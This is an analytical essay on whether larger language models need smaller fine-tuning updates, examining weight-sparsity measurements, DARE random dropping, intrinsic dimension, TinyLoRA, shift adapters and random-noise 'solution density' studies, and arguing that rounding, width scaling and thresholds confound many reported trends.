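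A tolerance of 0.0001 is even looser. Shiromani measured a DPO update in OLMo-2-1B at 0.085% of the weights' norm, which is about 0.00002 per weight if typical weights are 1/√n. Two models with updates this small would agree to within 0.0001 on almost every weight, even if training had changed entirely different weights in each. The perfect match in the repeated runs is therefore weak evidence that the second run found the same solution.

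### Unchanged weights at each step

Miahi and Belilovsky (2026), in *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL*, measured how many weights change in a single step of reinforcement learning. They trained five models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters on mathematics problems for 400 steps, at a learning rate of 0.000003. At each step, about 99% of the weights kept the same bfloat16 value, even though about 99% of the gradients were not zero, because rounding hid most of the changes.

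More weights changed when they raised the learning rate, but they couldn't raise it far because rates above about 0.000005 made training unstable. The same effect appeared at the start of each run, when the learning rate climbed from zero to its full value over the first 20 steps. The share of unchanged weights fell from nearly 100% to about 98% during those steps, then settled between 99% and 99.5%. Zhu and colleagues also tried a higher learning rate, and most of the unchanged weights started to change.

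Small steps lost in rounding can still add up, because training programs commonly keep a second copy of the weights in a 32-bit format, called the master weights. The optimizer updates this copy, and the program rounds it to bfloat16 each time it runs the model. The rounded value changes once enough small steps accumulate. For a weight of 0.01, Miahi and Belilovsky estimate that this takes about 13 steps in the same direction. Even with master weights, more than 99.4% of the weights in a 1.5-billion-parameter model looked unchanged from one step to the next. Both papers cite a separate finding that the effect mostly or entirely disappears when the whole model uses 32-bit numbers.

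The 99% figure was about the same at every size. Miahi and Belilovsky give a finer comparison, in which four copies of each model trained separately for eight steps before exchanging their changes, all at a learning rate of 0.000001. The share of changes large enough to survive rounding, including small ones carried over from earlier rounds, was 3.9% in Qwen2.5-1.5B, 3.6% in the 3-billion-parameter model and 5.2% in the 7-billion-parameter model. The largest model had the highest share, the opposite of the pattern in the Tülu models.

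That fits the size of the pretrained weights. The median weight was 0.0177 in the 1.5-billion-parameter model and 0.0099 in the 7-billion one, so a step of the same length changed the larger model's weights proportionally more. But weights don't always shrink with width. The median in the 0.5-billion model was 0.0114, about half what the 1/√n rule would predict from the 1.5-billion model.

### A baseline for unchanged weights

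We can work out how many weights should stay the same if every weight moves and only rounding hides the movement. Suppose the pretrained weights follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ, and training moves each weight by a random amount that follows a bell curve with standard deviation s. A weight keeps its stored value if it moves by less than about 1/360 of its size, a middle value between 1/512 and 1/256. The expected share of unchanged weights is then

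(2/π) × arctan(σ ÷ 360s)

This gives the results below if σ is 1/√n and s is 0.00003 at a width of 1,024, again assuming that steps cancel to the same degree at every width.

| Learning rate | Width 1,024 | Width 4,096 | Width 16,384 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 79% | 61% | 40% |
| Proportional to 1/√n | 79% | 79% | 79% |
| Proportional to 1/n | 79% | 89% | 95% |

At a constant learning rate, wider models change a larger share of their weights, because their weights are typically smaller and the gaps between stored values are smaller too. If the rate falls as 1/n, wider models change a smaller share. The unchanged share in the last row rises from 79% to 95%, even though aligned updates change the features by the same amount at every width.

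A modest difference in learning rate could produce such a gap between the Tülu models. By the same reasoning, with the tolerance of 0.00001, shares of 81.4% and 95.2% imply that the larger model's weights moved about 2.5 times less far. A learning rate 2.5 times lower would be enough to explain this. The 70-billion-parameter model is twice as wide as the 8-billion one, so the 1/n rule alone would lower the learning rate by a factor of 2. Unless we know the learning rates, the comparison is not evidence of reuse.

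The explanation based on familiar data seems incomplete. By the same formula, the weights must have moved about 25 times as far as in the Tülu 8B run for only 6.8% of them to stay the same. Unfamiliar data could account for part of that difference by making the gradients agree more from one step to the next. But Mukherjee and colleagues relied partly on released models, so the learning rate and the length of training may have differed as well.

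In Zhu and colleagues' larger collection, the share of unchanged weights doesn't rise or fall steadily with model size. In the Qwen3 family, 79% of weights were unchanged in a 4-billion-parameter model, 70% to 80% in three 8-billion models, and 68% in a 14-billion model. The share was 92% in a 30-billion model, but that model is a mixture of experts. The training recipes also differed between models.

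### Is there a real structure beneath the rounding?

Zhu and colleagues accept that rounding makes the pattern visible, but argue that the pattern reflects a real tendency for training to change certain weights. They compared five versions of one 1.5-billion-parameter model, trained with different data and algorithms. For each pair, they divided the number of weights that had changed in both versions by the number that had changed in either. In a middle layer, this ratio was between 0.55 and 0.60 for every type of matrix, compared with 0.37 to 0.47 expected by chance. The changed weights also formed stripes along rows or columns, which stayed in the same places as training continued.

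Next, they rotated or reordered the weights in two layers of Qwen3-4B without changing the model's function. After training, the overlap with a run on the original model fell to chance in those two layers and stayed high in the others. They conclude that the structure of the pretrained weights determines where reinforcement learning makes changes.

However, rounding would produce most of this overlap even if training favored no particular weights. Small weights are the most likely to show a change after rounding, and every run from the same base model starts with the same small weights. In the bell-curve model above, two runs that each change 60% of the weights should overlap by about 0.55, compared with 0.43 by chance. Mukherjee and colleagues trained a model twice with different random seeds and found that 60.5% of the weights changed in one run had also changed in the other. The bell-curve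 model predicts about 60%, compared with 36.7% by chance.

Rotating a layer mixes its weights, so the small ones end up in different positions and the overlap should disappear. Zhu and colleagues also found that reinforcement learning avoids what they call principal weights, the largest entries in a simplified version of each matrix. These weights are probably larger than average, so changes to them are harder to see.

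Zhu and colleagues object that precision can't be the whole explanation, because their training software adds up small changes in 32-bit precision. But most steps cancel out. One of their standard runs made 1,280 updates at a learning rate of 0.000001. If the steps were unrelated, a weight would move by about 0.000036, which is close to the smallest change that would be visible in a weight of 0.01. Many weights would look unchanged even though training had moved all of them.

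The stripes are harder to explain, unless whole rows or columns have unusually small weights. Zhu and colleagues also tried training only half of the weights at a time. The model's behaviour moved away from the base model more slowly when they trained the principal weights than when they trained the others. Rounding may contribute to this difference too, since larger weights need more steps before the rounded model changes. Comparing principal weights with other weights of the same size would separate the two explanations.

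Even if the preference is real, it is evidence about where training changes a model, not about whether larger models change less. The count also doesn't measure what the changes do. Huang, Meng and colleagues (2026) argue in *Beyond Magnitude* that the direction of these updates matters more than their size.

### Dropping most of an update at random

Yu, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models are Super Mario*, deleted parts of finished updates using DARE (drop and rescale), which sets a randomly chosen fraction p of an update's entries to zero and multiplies the others by 1/(1 − p). With p = 0.9, nine entries in ten are set to zero and the rest become ten times larger.

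Removing 90% of the update left many models that had been through supervised fine-tuning performing about as well as before. WizardMath-70B, a version of Llama 2 fine-tuned on mathematics, still did well with 99% removed, while the versions with 7 and 13 billion parameters failed at that level. Yu and colleagues report that larger models tolerate a higher p. They also conclude that supervised fine-tuning unlocks abilities the pretrained model already had, which is close to a claim of mechanism reuse.

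Their mathematical argument is that rescaling keeps each layer's output the same on average over all the random choices of what to drop. The rescaling is essential. With 90% of the entries dropped, the hidden vectors of WizardMath-7B had a cosine similarity of more than 0.95 with the originals, but only about 0.68 without rescaling. (A cosine similarity of 1 means that two vectors point in the same direction.)

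But an average can hide large errors, and a developer drops the entries only once. In *DARE the Extreme*, Deng, Zhao and colleagues (2024) therefore calculated a limit on how far a single random choice of entries to drop is likely to shift the output.

### Why wider models tolerate more dropping

Each output of ΔWh is a sum of n products. Suppose that they all have the same size c and the same sign, as in the aligned updates described earlier. The full sum is nc. After dropping, about (1 − p)n terms survive, and each is now c/(1 − p), so the expected sum is still nc. But the number of survivors varies by chance, with a standard deviation of √(np(1 − p)). Multiplying this by c/(1 − p) and dividing by nc gives the relative noise:

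√(p ÷ ((1 − p)n))

With 99% of the entries dropped, the noise falls by half each time the width quadruples.

| Width | Entries kept per row | Relative noise |
|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 10 | 31% |
| 4,096 | 41 | 16% |
| 16,384 | 164 | 8% |

Keeping only part of a fine-tuning update is like polling part of a population, where the error depends on how many people answer rather than on their share of the population. If two models tolerate the same noise, the share of the update they need to keep falls roughly as 1/n, even if fine-tuning changed their computations in the same way.

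The published results roughly follow this rule. The scores below, from Deng and colleagues, are percentages of school mathematics problems solved before and after dropping. Yu and colleagues describe the results for the two larger models.

| Model | Width | Share dropped | Relative noise | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WizardMath-7B | 4,096 | 95% | 7% | 54.9 to 47.1 |
| WizardMath-70B | 8,192 | 99% | 11% | Performs well |
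| WizardMath-13B | 5,120 | 99% | 14% | Fails |
| MetaMath-Qwen2-0.5B | 896 | 95% | 15% | 42.0 to 0 |
| WizardMath-7B | 4,096 | 99% | 16% | 54.9 to 0 |

Every case with noise of 14% or more failed. The 0.5-billion model failed with 95% dropped and the 7-billion model with 99%, at nearly the same noise. But noise doesn't fully account for the results. WizardMath-7B lost about a seventh of its score at 7% noise, while WizardMath-70B did well at 11%, so the largest model seems to tolerate more noise than its width explains. Its update might have been smaller relative to its weights, or it might cope better with noise in general. Reuse is another possibility, but these results don't show whether it is the cause.

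In real updates, the products don't all have the same sign. For a hidden vector along the direction that the update stretches most, this multiplies the noise by the square root of the update's stable rank, which is about seven at a stable rank of 50. The noise still falls as 1/√n if the stable rank doesn't grow with width, and Gröger and colleagues found that it doesn't in narrow fine-tuning. If the signs were completely unrelated, the relative noise would be √(p/(1 − p)) at any width, or about 10 at p = 0.99.

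Deng and colleagues found signs of this extra noise in BERT, which has a width of 768. When DARE drops 99% of the update, it multiplies the remaining entries by 100. But the output stayed closest to the original with a multiplier of about 56 on one task and about 30 on another. A smaller multiplier reduces the noise, though it also weakens the update's intended effect. If all the products were aligned, the best multiplier in a single layer would be about 89. The lower values found in BERT imply 2.5 to 4 times as much noise as in that case, though some of it may have built up over the model's 12 layers.

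A smaller multiplier also helped some of the models that had failed. With 99% dropped, WizardMath-7B went from solving none of the problems to solving about 35%, and the 0.5-billion-parameter model reached about 19%.

### When dropping fails

Random dropping also fails when the update is too large. WizardCoder-Python-13B is a fine-tuned version of Code Llama, which is a version of Llama 2 trained on another 500 billion tokens of mostly code. Yu and colleagues first measured the model's update from Llama 2, which included that extra training. The update's entries were often larger than 0.01, and dropping 10% of them cut the model's score on a programming test from 63.4% to zero. Measured from Code Llama, the entries were usually below 0.0002. Yu and colleagues suggest that DARE works when entries stay within about 0.002.

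Deng and colleagues found a similar case in MetaMath-llema-7B, whose fine-tuning update had entries with an average size of 0.017. Dropping a random 10% of the entries lowered the model's score from 64.5% to 51%, and dropping 30% lowered it to zero. When they dropped the smallest entries instead, the model still solved 47.5% of the problems with half of the update gone.

The reason is that the noise competes with the layer's normal output. If the entries of the hidden vector have similar sizes, then compared with the pretrained output the noise is about

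√(p ÷ (1 − p)) × relative Frobenius change

For p = 0.99, the first factor is about 10. A 1% update therefore adds noise equal to about 10% of the normal output, and a 10% update adds about as much noise as there is output. So tolerance for dropping is partly another measure of relative Frobenius change, and the 1/√n baseline again predicts that wider models will tolerate more dropping.

This also undermines the argument that fine-tuning only unlocks abilities. Yu and colleagues support that argument by applying DARE to the complete fine-tuned weights instead of the update. Dropping 10% of them reduced WizardMath-13B's score from 64.2% to 0.4%, which they take to mean that the knowledge was in the pretrained weights. But dropping 10% of the complete weights adds noise equal to about a third of the layer's normal output, three times the noise from dropping 99% of a 1% update. Because the pretrained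 weights are larger, they would be more fragile in this test wherever the knowledge was.

DARE relies on dropping entries without regard to which ones help. Tang, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *A Unified View of Delta Parameter Editing in Post-Trained Large-Scale Models*, explain DARE by the law of large numbers. Across so many entries, the loss from shrinking some of them cancels the gain from enlarging others. To test this, they rescaled positive and negative entries by different factors, and accuracy on mathematics problems stayed between 74% and 76%. When they instead chose the factor by the sign of each entry multiplied by its gradient, which roughly separates the entries that reduce the error from those that increase it, accuracy fell to between 0% and 27%. In other experiments, they reversed the sign of randomly chosen entries and enlarged the others to compensate, and the models still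 did about as well.

With the right training recipe, a small model can lose as much of its fine-tuning update as a large one and still keep its score. Deng and colleagues fine-tuned a Qwen model with 0.5 billion parameters, with and without a penalty on distance from the pretrained weights. Without the penalty, the model's mathematics score dropped sharply when they removed 90% of the update. With a strong enough penalty, the model kept its score even with 99% removed. WizardMath-70B, which is 140 times the size, had also kept its score with 99% removed.

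## How few trained parameters a larger model needs

A researcher can restrict training from the start by training only a few parameters, instead of deleting parts of a finished update. Morris and colleagues base their claim that larger models require smaller updates on the smallest number of trained parameters that still works. That number often falls as model size increases, but training even one parameter can change billions of weights by a large amount.

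### Intrinsic dimension

Aghajanyan and colleagues trained d numbers and used a fixed random projection to turn them into a change to every weight in the model. With d = 1, training can only move the model along one random line through the space of possible weights. With d = 2, training can move it within a plane, and so on. The intrinsic dimension of a task is the smallest d at which the model reaches 90% of its score under full fine-tuning. If full fine-tuning reaches 85%, the target is 76.5%.

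They tested this on MRPC and QQP. In MRPC, the model judges whether two sentences mean the same thing, and there are about 3,700 training pairs. QQP is a similar task with 363,000 pairs of questions. In one version of the method, some of the d numbers set how strongly the projection acts on each layer.

| Model | MRPC, with layer scales | MRPC, without | QQP, with layer scales | QQP, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
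| BERT-Base | 1,608 | 1,861 | 8,030 | 9,295 |
| BERT-Large | 1,037 | 2,493 | 1,200 | 1,389 |
| RoBERTa-Base | 896 | 1,000 | 896 | 1,389 |
| RoBERTa-Large | 207 | 322 | 774 | 774 |

The finding that RoBERTa-Large, which has some 355 million weights, needs about 200 trained parameters became well known. In seven of the eight comparisons here, the larger model of a family needs fewer trained parameters. The exception is BERT on MRPC when the projection has no layer scales, so the direction of the trend can depend on the projection.

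If size made no difference, d would stay roughly constant as models grow, at least where a model's outputs change linearly with its weights. Lee and colleagues proved that very wide networks behave this way. Learning then depends on the model's initial answers and on how similar the gradients of different examples are. Projecting onto d random directions preserves those similarities with an error of about 1/√d, or 7% for d = 200, however many weights the model has. A steady fall in d would therefore be evidence that larger pretrained models already sort the examples better.

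Aghajanyan and colleagues found that larger models needed fewer trained parameters on MRPC, across eight families of models including T5 and XLNet. But they used models other groups had released, because pretraining one recipe at many sizes was too expensive. Pretraining can lower the number of parameters needed even when a model's size stays fixed. When they pretrained RoBERTa-Base from scratch, its intrinsic dimension fell throughout the 200,000 steps. RoBERTa-Base also needs fewer trained parameters on MRPC than BERT-Large, which is about three times as big.

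The target of 90% of full fine-tuning's accuracy is also easier than it sounds. About two-thirds of MRPC's pairs are paraphrases, so a model that always answers "yes" scores around 67%. If full fine-tuning reaches 90%, the target is 81%, which requires about 60% of the improvement over always answering "yes". If a weaker model reaches 85% with full fine-tuning, its target requires about 53% of the improvement. On this task the relative threshold is slightly harder for the better model to reach, so it can't explain the trend.

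### Thirteen numbers

Most random directions do little for any given task. TinyLoRA, the method that Morris and colleagues introduced, takes its directions from the pretrained matrix. Any matrix can be written as W = UΣVᵀ, where the columns of V are its principal input directions, the columns of U are the output directions that W sends them to, and Σ contains the singular values. TinyLoRA keeps only the strongest r of these directions, normally two, and adds an update built from them:

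W′ = W + UΣ(v₁P₁ + … + vᵤPᵤ)Vᵀ

Each P is a fixed random matrix with r rows and r columns. Training changes only the numbers v₁ to vᵤ, and several weight matrices can share them, so a single number can adjust the whole model.

Morris and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The model solved 91% of the test problems with 13 trained parameters (26 bytes) and 95% with 120. Supervised training on worked solutions reached only 83% and 84% with the same numbers of parameters, and worked best with a million or more.

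Their explanation is that a worked solution contains many details that don't affect whether the answer is right, and supervised training pushes the model to reproduce them all. A reward for a correct answer carries at most one bit of information per attempt, but that information is relevant. If they are right, the number of trained parameters a model needs depends heavily on whether it is trained to reproduce those details or only to get the answer right.

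Prasad, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Effective Reasoning Chains Reduce Intrinsic Dimensionality*, found an even larger effect of this kind. They fine-tuned Gemma-3 4B with LoRA on one set of problems, with the solutions written in 14 different ways, and looked for the smallest LoRA that reached a given training accuracy. It had 1.49 million parameters when the solutions were short programs and 5,246 million, about 3,500 times as many, when the training data gave only final answers. The second figure exceeds the size of the model because a full-rank LoRA trains two large matrices for each one it adapts.

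### A threshold that the larger model passes untrained

Morris and colleagues plotted the smallest update that each Qwen2.5 model needed to reach 95% of its fully fine-tuned score. Larger models needed fewer trained parameters, and the researchers suggest that models with trillions of parameters may need to train just a handful for many tasks. On GSM8K, very small updates improved only the larger models.

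A larger model usually starts with a higher score, so it may need to improve less. In a separate set of runs with harder training problems, full fine-tuning brought the 7-billion-parameter model to 91.7% on GSM8K. The 95% threshold would then be 87.1%, but the model's listed score before fine-tuning is already 88.2%, so by this standard it needs no trained parameters. The 3-billion-parameter model starts at 76.0% and passes its threshold of 82.7% with between 16 and 63 trained parameters.

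Morris and colleagues report two different starting scores for the 7-billion-parameter model on GSM8K. They give 76% in the main text but 88.2% in the results table, which lists 76.0% for the 3-billion-parameter model. The table takes its untrained scores from an earlier study, so a different prompt or scoring method might explain the difference. Training 13 numbers brings the 7-billion-parameter model to 91% or 92%, which is an improvement of 15 points from the lower starting score but less than 4 from the higher one.

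Prasad and colleagues use the same accuracy target for every condition, rather than a threshold based on each condition's own maximum, because the maximum differs between conditions. That works for a single model, but across model sizes a common target would favour whichever model starts with higher accuracy.

### The share of the gain recovered

A fairer comparison is the share of full fine-tuning's improvement over the starting score that a small update recovers. The table below gives this share for the average of six mathematics benchmarks, on which full fine-tuning improved the two models by almost the same amount, 15.3 points for the 3-billion-parameter model and 14.9 for the 7-billion-parameter one.

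The update sizes match a regular pattern. TinyLoRA adapts seven matrices in each block, which comes to 252 in the smaller model's 36 blocks and 196 in the larger model's 28.

| Trained numbers | 3B: count | 3B: gain recovered | 7B: count | 7B: gain recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One per 16 matrices | 16 | 29% | 13 | 66% |
| One per 4 matrices | 63 | 47% | 49 | 62% |
| One per matrix | 252 | 80% | 196 | 87% |
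| Two per matrix | 504 | 88% | 392 | 95% |
| 32 per matrix | 8,064 | 82% | 6,272 | 91% |
| 512 per matrix | 129,024 | 93% | 100,352 | 96% |

The larger model recovers more in every row, so its advantage isn't just due to a higher starting score or the relative threshold. But the gap is large only in the first row. With one trained number per matrix, the gap is about 6 points, and the 7-billion model's results vary by nearly as much, since training 49 numbers did slightly worse than training 13.

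Two of the six benchmarks are competition papers with only 30 and 40 problems, and they account for more than half of the larger model's total gain. Without them, the percentages in the first row become 34% and 53%. Morris and colleagues took the fully fine-tuned scores from the earlier study, so any difference in training or scoring between the two studies affects every percentage in the table.

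Models of equal size can differ more than these two do. Qwen2.5-Math-7B has the same architecture as the 7-billion model above but different pretraining. With 196 trained numbers, it recovered only 29% of its gain, compared with 87% for the model above. With 392, it recovered 70%. It also had more to gain, 22.3 points, and some of that may have been harder to reach with a small update. Qwen models needed about a tenth as many trained numbers as Llama models for the same performance. Morris and colleagues mention that Qwen's pretraining data may have included similar problems.

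### A small count can move the weights a long way

The 2×2 matrix from the start, with rows (4, 0) and (0, 3), shows how little the count constrains. Its principal directions are just its two inputs and two outputs, so Σ is the matrix itself. Suppose TinyLoRA trains one number, v. Here are three fixed matrices P that it could have drawn:

| Rows of P | v | Rows of the update | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
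| (0, 0), (0, 1) | 0.1 | (0, 0), (0, 0.3) | Reweighting |
| (0, 0), (1, 0) | 0.1 | (0, 0), (0.3, 0) | New connection |
| (1, 0), (0, 1) | 1 | (4, 0), (0, 3) | Doubling |

Each update has one trained number, so the count doesn't show whether an update reweights existing connections or adds a new one. With v = 1,000, the last update would be a thousand times as large as the matrix. A real P is random, so it would mix these effects. Because TinyLoRA uses W's own strong directions, it can't read from or write to anything outside them, but it can connect them in new ways.

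Kulkarni, Sartor and colleagues note in *How Low Can You Go* (2026) that, in practice, Adam limits each number's range to roughly the learning rate times the number of steps. The highest learning rate in the GSM8K runs of Morris and colleagues was 0.0002. Three passes through 7,500 problems in batches of 64 take about 350 steps, so v could reach at most about 0.07.

Because of this limit, the number of trained parameters a model needs partly reflects how far its weights have to move. If a small model has to change a matrix by twice as much as training one number allows, training several numbers makes the change possible because their effects add up. The model then appears to need more parameters, though a higher learning rate might also have worked. Morris and colleagues chose the best of seven learning rates at each update size, which helps unless the best rate was the highest they tried.

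Changing the training method can also improve the result for a given number of trained parameters. Kulkarni and colleagues trained TinyLoRA on ten models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, and compared reinforcement learning with a search that tries values of v and uses their scores to choose the next ones. The search stayed within the range that Adam could have reached. With two trained parameters in Qwen2.5-7B, the search beat reinforcement learning by 4.9 points on GSM8K, measured on randomly sampled answers. In three models from other families, the difference was at most 0.2 points. The smallest count found by gradient training is therefore only an upper limit on the number a model needs, and the gap between the two can differ between models.

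Model width affects the two methods differently. Because TinyLoRA multiplies its update by W's singular values, a given v changes a matrix by about the same proportion of its spectral norm at any width. The same v could still have more effect in larger models if their hidden vectors line up better with the matrix's strongest directions, or if each trained number controls more matrices.

The random projection has no such correction. If changing a trained parameter moves each weight by a similar amount in every model, the total distance the weights move grows as the square root of the number of weights. Aghajanyan and colleagues tried several learning rates for each model, which should remove most of this difference. Calculating the recovered gain would not remove it, because that corrects the scores, not the step sizes.

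### One constant vector per layer

Gröger and colleagues restricted what an update can do rather than how many parameters it contains. Their shift adapter, which adds one trained vector to the hidden vector after each layer, averaged 74.6% across 17 tasks and 18 models, compared with 74.5% for rank-8 LoRA and 62.0% without fine-tuning. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, the shift adapter has about 43,000 trained parameters and LoRA has 9.2 million.

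The shift adapter still trains thousands of times more parameters than TinyLoRA's 13, but its result is better evidence of reuse. A TinyLoRA update multiplies the hidden vector, so even with one trained number it can affect two inputs differently. The shift adapter adds the same vector whatever the input, so any difference in how inputs are handled must come from the frozen layers.

Gröger and colleagues also looked for a constant shift inside ordinary LoRA updates. If z is the vector entering a matrix and μ is its average over many inputs, the output that LoRA adds can be split exactly into two parts:

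ΔWz = ΔWμ + ΔW(z − μ)

Only the second part varies with the input. Keeping only the first part, as a constant vector at each matrix, preserved 85% of LoRA's gain on the tasks. The figure ranged from 66% on HellaSwag, where the model chooses the most plausible ending to a passage, to 99% on DBpedia, where it identifies the topic of an article.

When they removed the shared part instead, LoRA kept 61% of its gain, and two other ways of removing it left 84% and 75%. Either part can produce most of the improvement, so the other part's contribution isn't limited to 15%, and the shared part is largely sufficient but not necessary.

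Gröger and colleagues also report that LoRA moves the hidden vectors of different inputs in nearly the same direction, with an average cosine similarity of 0.91 to the shared direction. But an untrained LoRA with random weights scored 0.84 on the same measure. Hidden vectors share a large component, so almost any weight update will move them in similar directions. The experiments that keep or remove each part are much stronger evidence.

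The tasks are mostly multiple-choice questions and text classification, and some of the gain probably comes from learning how to answer. Accuracy rose from 51% to 98% on DBpedia, but only from 51% to 54% on MedMCQA, which consists of medical exam questions. Long training on new material could give a different result.

### What a constant vector can store

Two of the other tests used arbitrary rules that the models could not have learned in pretraining. In the cipher, the model replaces the first letter of the input according to a fixed substitution. In the lookup task, it answers with one of 26 unrelated words, depending on the input's first letter. With only the shared part, LoRA kept 84% of its gain on the cipher and 64% on the lookup task. It kept 88% on traits such as answering in French and 92% on simple operations such as copying the input.

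A constant vector can help with a lookup table, even though every letter needs a different answer, because the vector can contain the whole table and the frozen layers can pick out the right entry. When Gröger and colleagues trained shift adapters on larger tables, the number of correct entries rose to 216 of 300, then fell to 115 of 500. With a rank-1 LoRA, 95% of the entries in the largest table were correct.

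So a constant vector can add new content, and matching LoRA's score doesn't prove that the base model already had what the task needed. Performance on unseen cases is a better guide. After training on 8 of the 26 letters, a shift adapter correctly answered 28% of questions about those letters and 0.1% of questions about the others. When it learned a trait from 8 examples, it achieved 59% of the full gain on new instructions, and for the simple operations it achieved 68%, gains that it couldn't have made by storing eight answers.

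Gröger and colleagues then tried to predict when a shift adapter would succeed. They gave four models lists of made-up words and six rules for labelling them. Before any fine-tuning, they checked whether a linear classifier could predict the correct label from each model's hidden vectors.

| Rule | Linear classifier on the frozen model | Shift adapter |
|---|---|---|
| First letter, through a random table | 100% | 100% |
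| Number of words, remainder after dividing by 3 | 77% to 93% | 70% to 100% |
| Number of words, through a random table | 87% to 97% | 93% to 100% |
| Number of letters, remainder after dividing by 3 | 34% to 36% | 31% to 35% |
| Number of vowels, remainder after dividing by 3 | 34% to 40% | 36% to 40% |
| Random labels | 33% to 35% | 33% to 38% |

The shift adapter learned a rule only when the frozen model already represented the answer. LoRA was less limited. With rank 64, it scored 55% and 52% on the vowel rule in two models, compared with 37% and 36% for the shift adapter and 33% for guessing.

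The shift adapter also failed on a model that was early in pretraining. After OLMo-2-7B had trained on 9 billion tokens, LoRA could make it answer in at least 40 of 42 non-Latin writing systems, while a shift adapter worked in 7 or 8 and LoRA's shared part alone worked in none. At 105 billion tokens, the shared part worked in 37 to 40 and the shift adapter in 38 to 41. LoRA's success rate was about the same at both points, but a constant vector could replace it only at the later one, a difference that can't be detected from LoRA's score or parameter count.

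### Does the shared part matter more in larger models?

If reuse grows with size, the shared part should preserve more of the gain in larger models. Gröger and colleagues report figures for several sizes of two model families. The unrestricted updates in the last column have no limit on rank.

| Model | LoRA's gain on four tasks | Kept by shared part: four tasks | Kept: traits and operations | Kept: traits and operations, unrestricted update |
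|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 24 points | 79% | 96% | 79% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 15 points | 85% | 98% | 79% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 11 points | 86% | 96% | 54% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 8 points | 95% | 95% | 69% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 19 points | 74% | 92% | 73% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 15 points | 78% | 92% | 88% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 14 points | 90% | 89% | 90% |

On the four tasks, the share of the gain kept by the shared part rises with model size in both families. Growing reuse would produce this rise, but the gain itself also shrinks, to a third of its original size in the Qwen models. The mix of tasks may also matter, because across all models the shared part kept about 95% of the gain on the two classification tasks and 66% on HellaSwag. If larger models have less left to gain on HellaSwag than on the other tasks, the combined share would rise even if the share for each task stayed the same.

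For the traits and operations, LoRA's share stays flat or falls slightly as model size increases. With unrestricted updates, the share rises in the Llama models and falls unevenly in the Qwen models. These results don't support a general trend with size.

The shift adapter stayed within about one percentage point of LoRA in every model, from 0.5 to 27 billion parameters. By this test, even the smallest models already had most of what these tasks needed. The number of trained values rose about 15-fold, from 21,504 in the smallest model to 327,680 in the largest, because the adapter has one value for each entry of the hidden vector in each layer. This increase follows from the adapter's design, so it isn't evidence that the largest model needed a bigger update.

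## Random changes of equal size in small and large models

TinyLoRA and the shift adapter still need training to find a useful change. Gan and Isola skipped training and added random noise to the weights, which often improved the score in larger models. Their experiment fixes the size of the change and counts how often it helps. It doesn't measure how far a model has to move to gain a skill, so it doesn't show that larger models need to move less, even though random changes often improve them.

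### Solution density

For each perturbed model, Gan and Isola drew a separate random number for every weight, from a bell curve with standard deviation σ = 0.005. They define solution density as the probability that such noise raises the model's score by at least a margin m:

δ(m) = P[s(θ + ε) ≥ s(θ) + m]

Here θ stands for the pretrained weights, ε for the noise, and s for the score on a task.

Gan and Isola used the same σ for Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. Density rose steadily with model size at every margin they tried. With a margin of zero, the share of 500 perturbed models that at least matched the original rose from 0% to 64% on GSM8K and from 8% to 60% on Countdown, which requires combining given numbers to reach a target. They describe large models as surrounded by a "thicket" of task experts, whereas in small models a good solution is a needle in a haystack.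 In the conference version of the abstract, they write of "smaller or insufficiently trained models", so they don't attribute the difference to size alone.

A toy experiment by Gan and Isola supports the role of pretraining. They trained a small network to continue several kinds of curve, such as straight lines, sine waves and square waves, then added noise to its weights. The perturbed networks continued a given line in many different ways that resembled the training curves, and some of them fitted the line well. Noise of a similar size had almost no effect on an untrained network. This looks like mechanism reuse, where the noise changes which of its learned behaviours the network shows, but the experiment didn't vary the network's size.

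A density of 64% in the language models is less remarkable than it sounds. If the scores of perturbed models follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 5 points, the density depends on how much the noise raises or lowers their average score.

| Average effect of the noise | At least as good as the original | At least 5 points better |
|---|---|---|
| −20 points | Less than 0.01% | Practically none |
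| −5 points | 16% | 2% |
| None | 50% | 16% |
| +2 points | 66% | 27% |

A model that merely tolerates the noise would have a density of about 50% at a margin of zero, and a substantial density at a margin of 5 points. Most of the rise from 0% to 64% could therefore be because the noise wrecks small models and leaves large ones roughly intact. Altaf's random updates, for example, badly damaged the small model Qwen3-0.6B.

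Gan and Isola ranked 500 perturbed models on seven tasks and found that the rankings agreed less in larger models. They interpret this as a greater diversity of specialists, but tolerance might explain this second trend too. Noise that damages a model overall will lower its scores on all tasks together, so the rankings should agree more in models that tolerate noise poorly.

### What the same σ does at different widths

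The noise moves a model a total distance of about σ times the square root of its number of parameters, or about 112 for the 0.5-billion-parameter model and 894 for the 32-billion one. Each perturbation therefore moved the largest model eight times as far as the smallest.

The effect of the noise on a single layer grows with the layer's width. If the entries of the incoming vector have size 1, the noise changes each output of an n×n matrix by a sum of n random terms of size σ, or about σ√n. This is 0.15 in the smallest model, which has a width of 896, and 0.36 in the largest, which has a width of 5,120. If typical pretrained weights have size 1/√n, the pretrained outputs have size 1 at both widths, so the disturbance relative to the output is more than twice as large in the largest model. This confound would make the largest model do worse, but it did better.

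The first of two reasons to doubt this reading is that later layers may average out the noise. Suppose a later layer adds up n outputs with matching signs. The signal is then n, while the noise, whose signs are random, is √n × σ√n = σn. The noise is therefore σ, or 0.5%, of the signal at every width, and the larger model is no longer at a disadvantage.

Real weights also don't reliably follow the 1/√n rule. Miahi and Belilovsky's median weights for three Qwen2.5 models, described earlier, can be used to check this roughly. For a bell curve, the standard deviation is about 1.5 times the median size. The table gives the noise as a percentage of the pretrained output.

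| Model | Width | Per output, weights of 1/√n | Per output, measured weights | After pooling, measured weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 896 | 15% | 30% | 1.0% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 1,536 | 20% | 19% | 0.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 3,584 | 30% | 34% | 0.6% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 5,120 | 36% | No median available | No median available |

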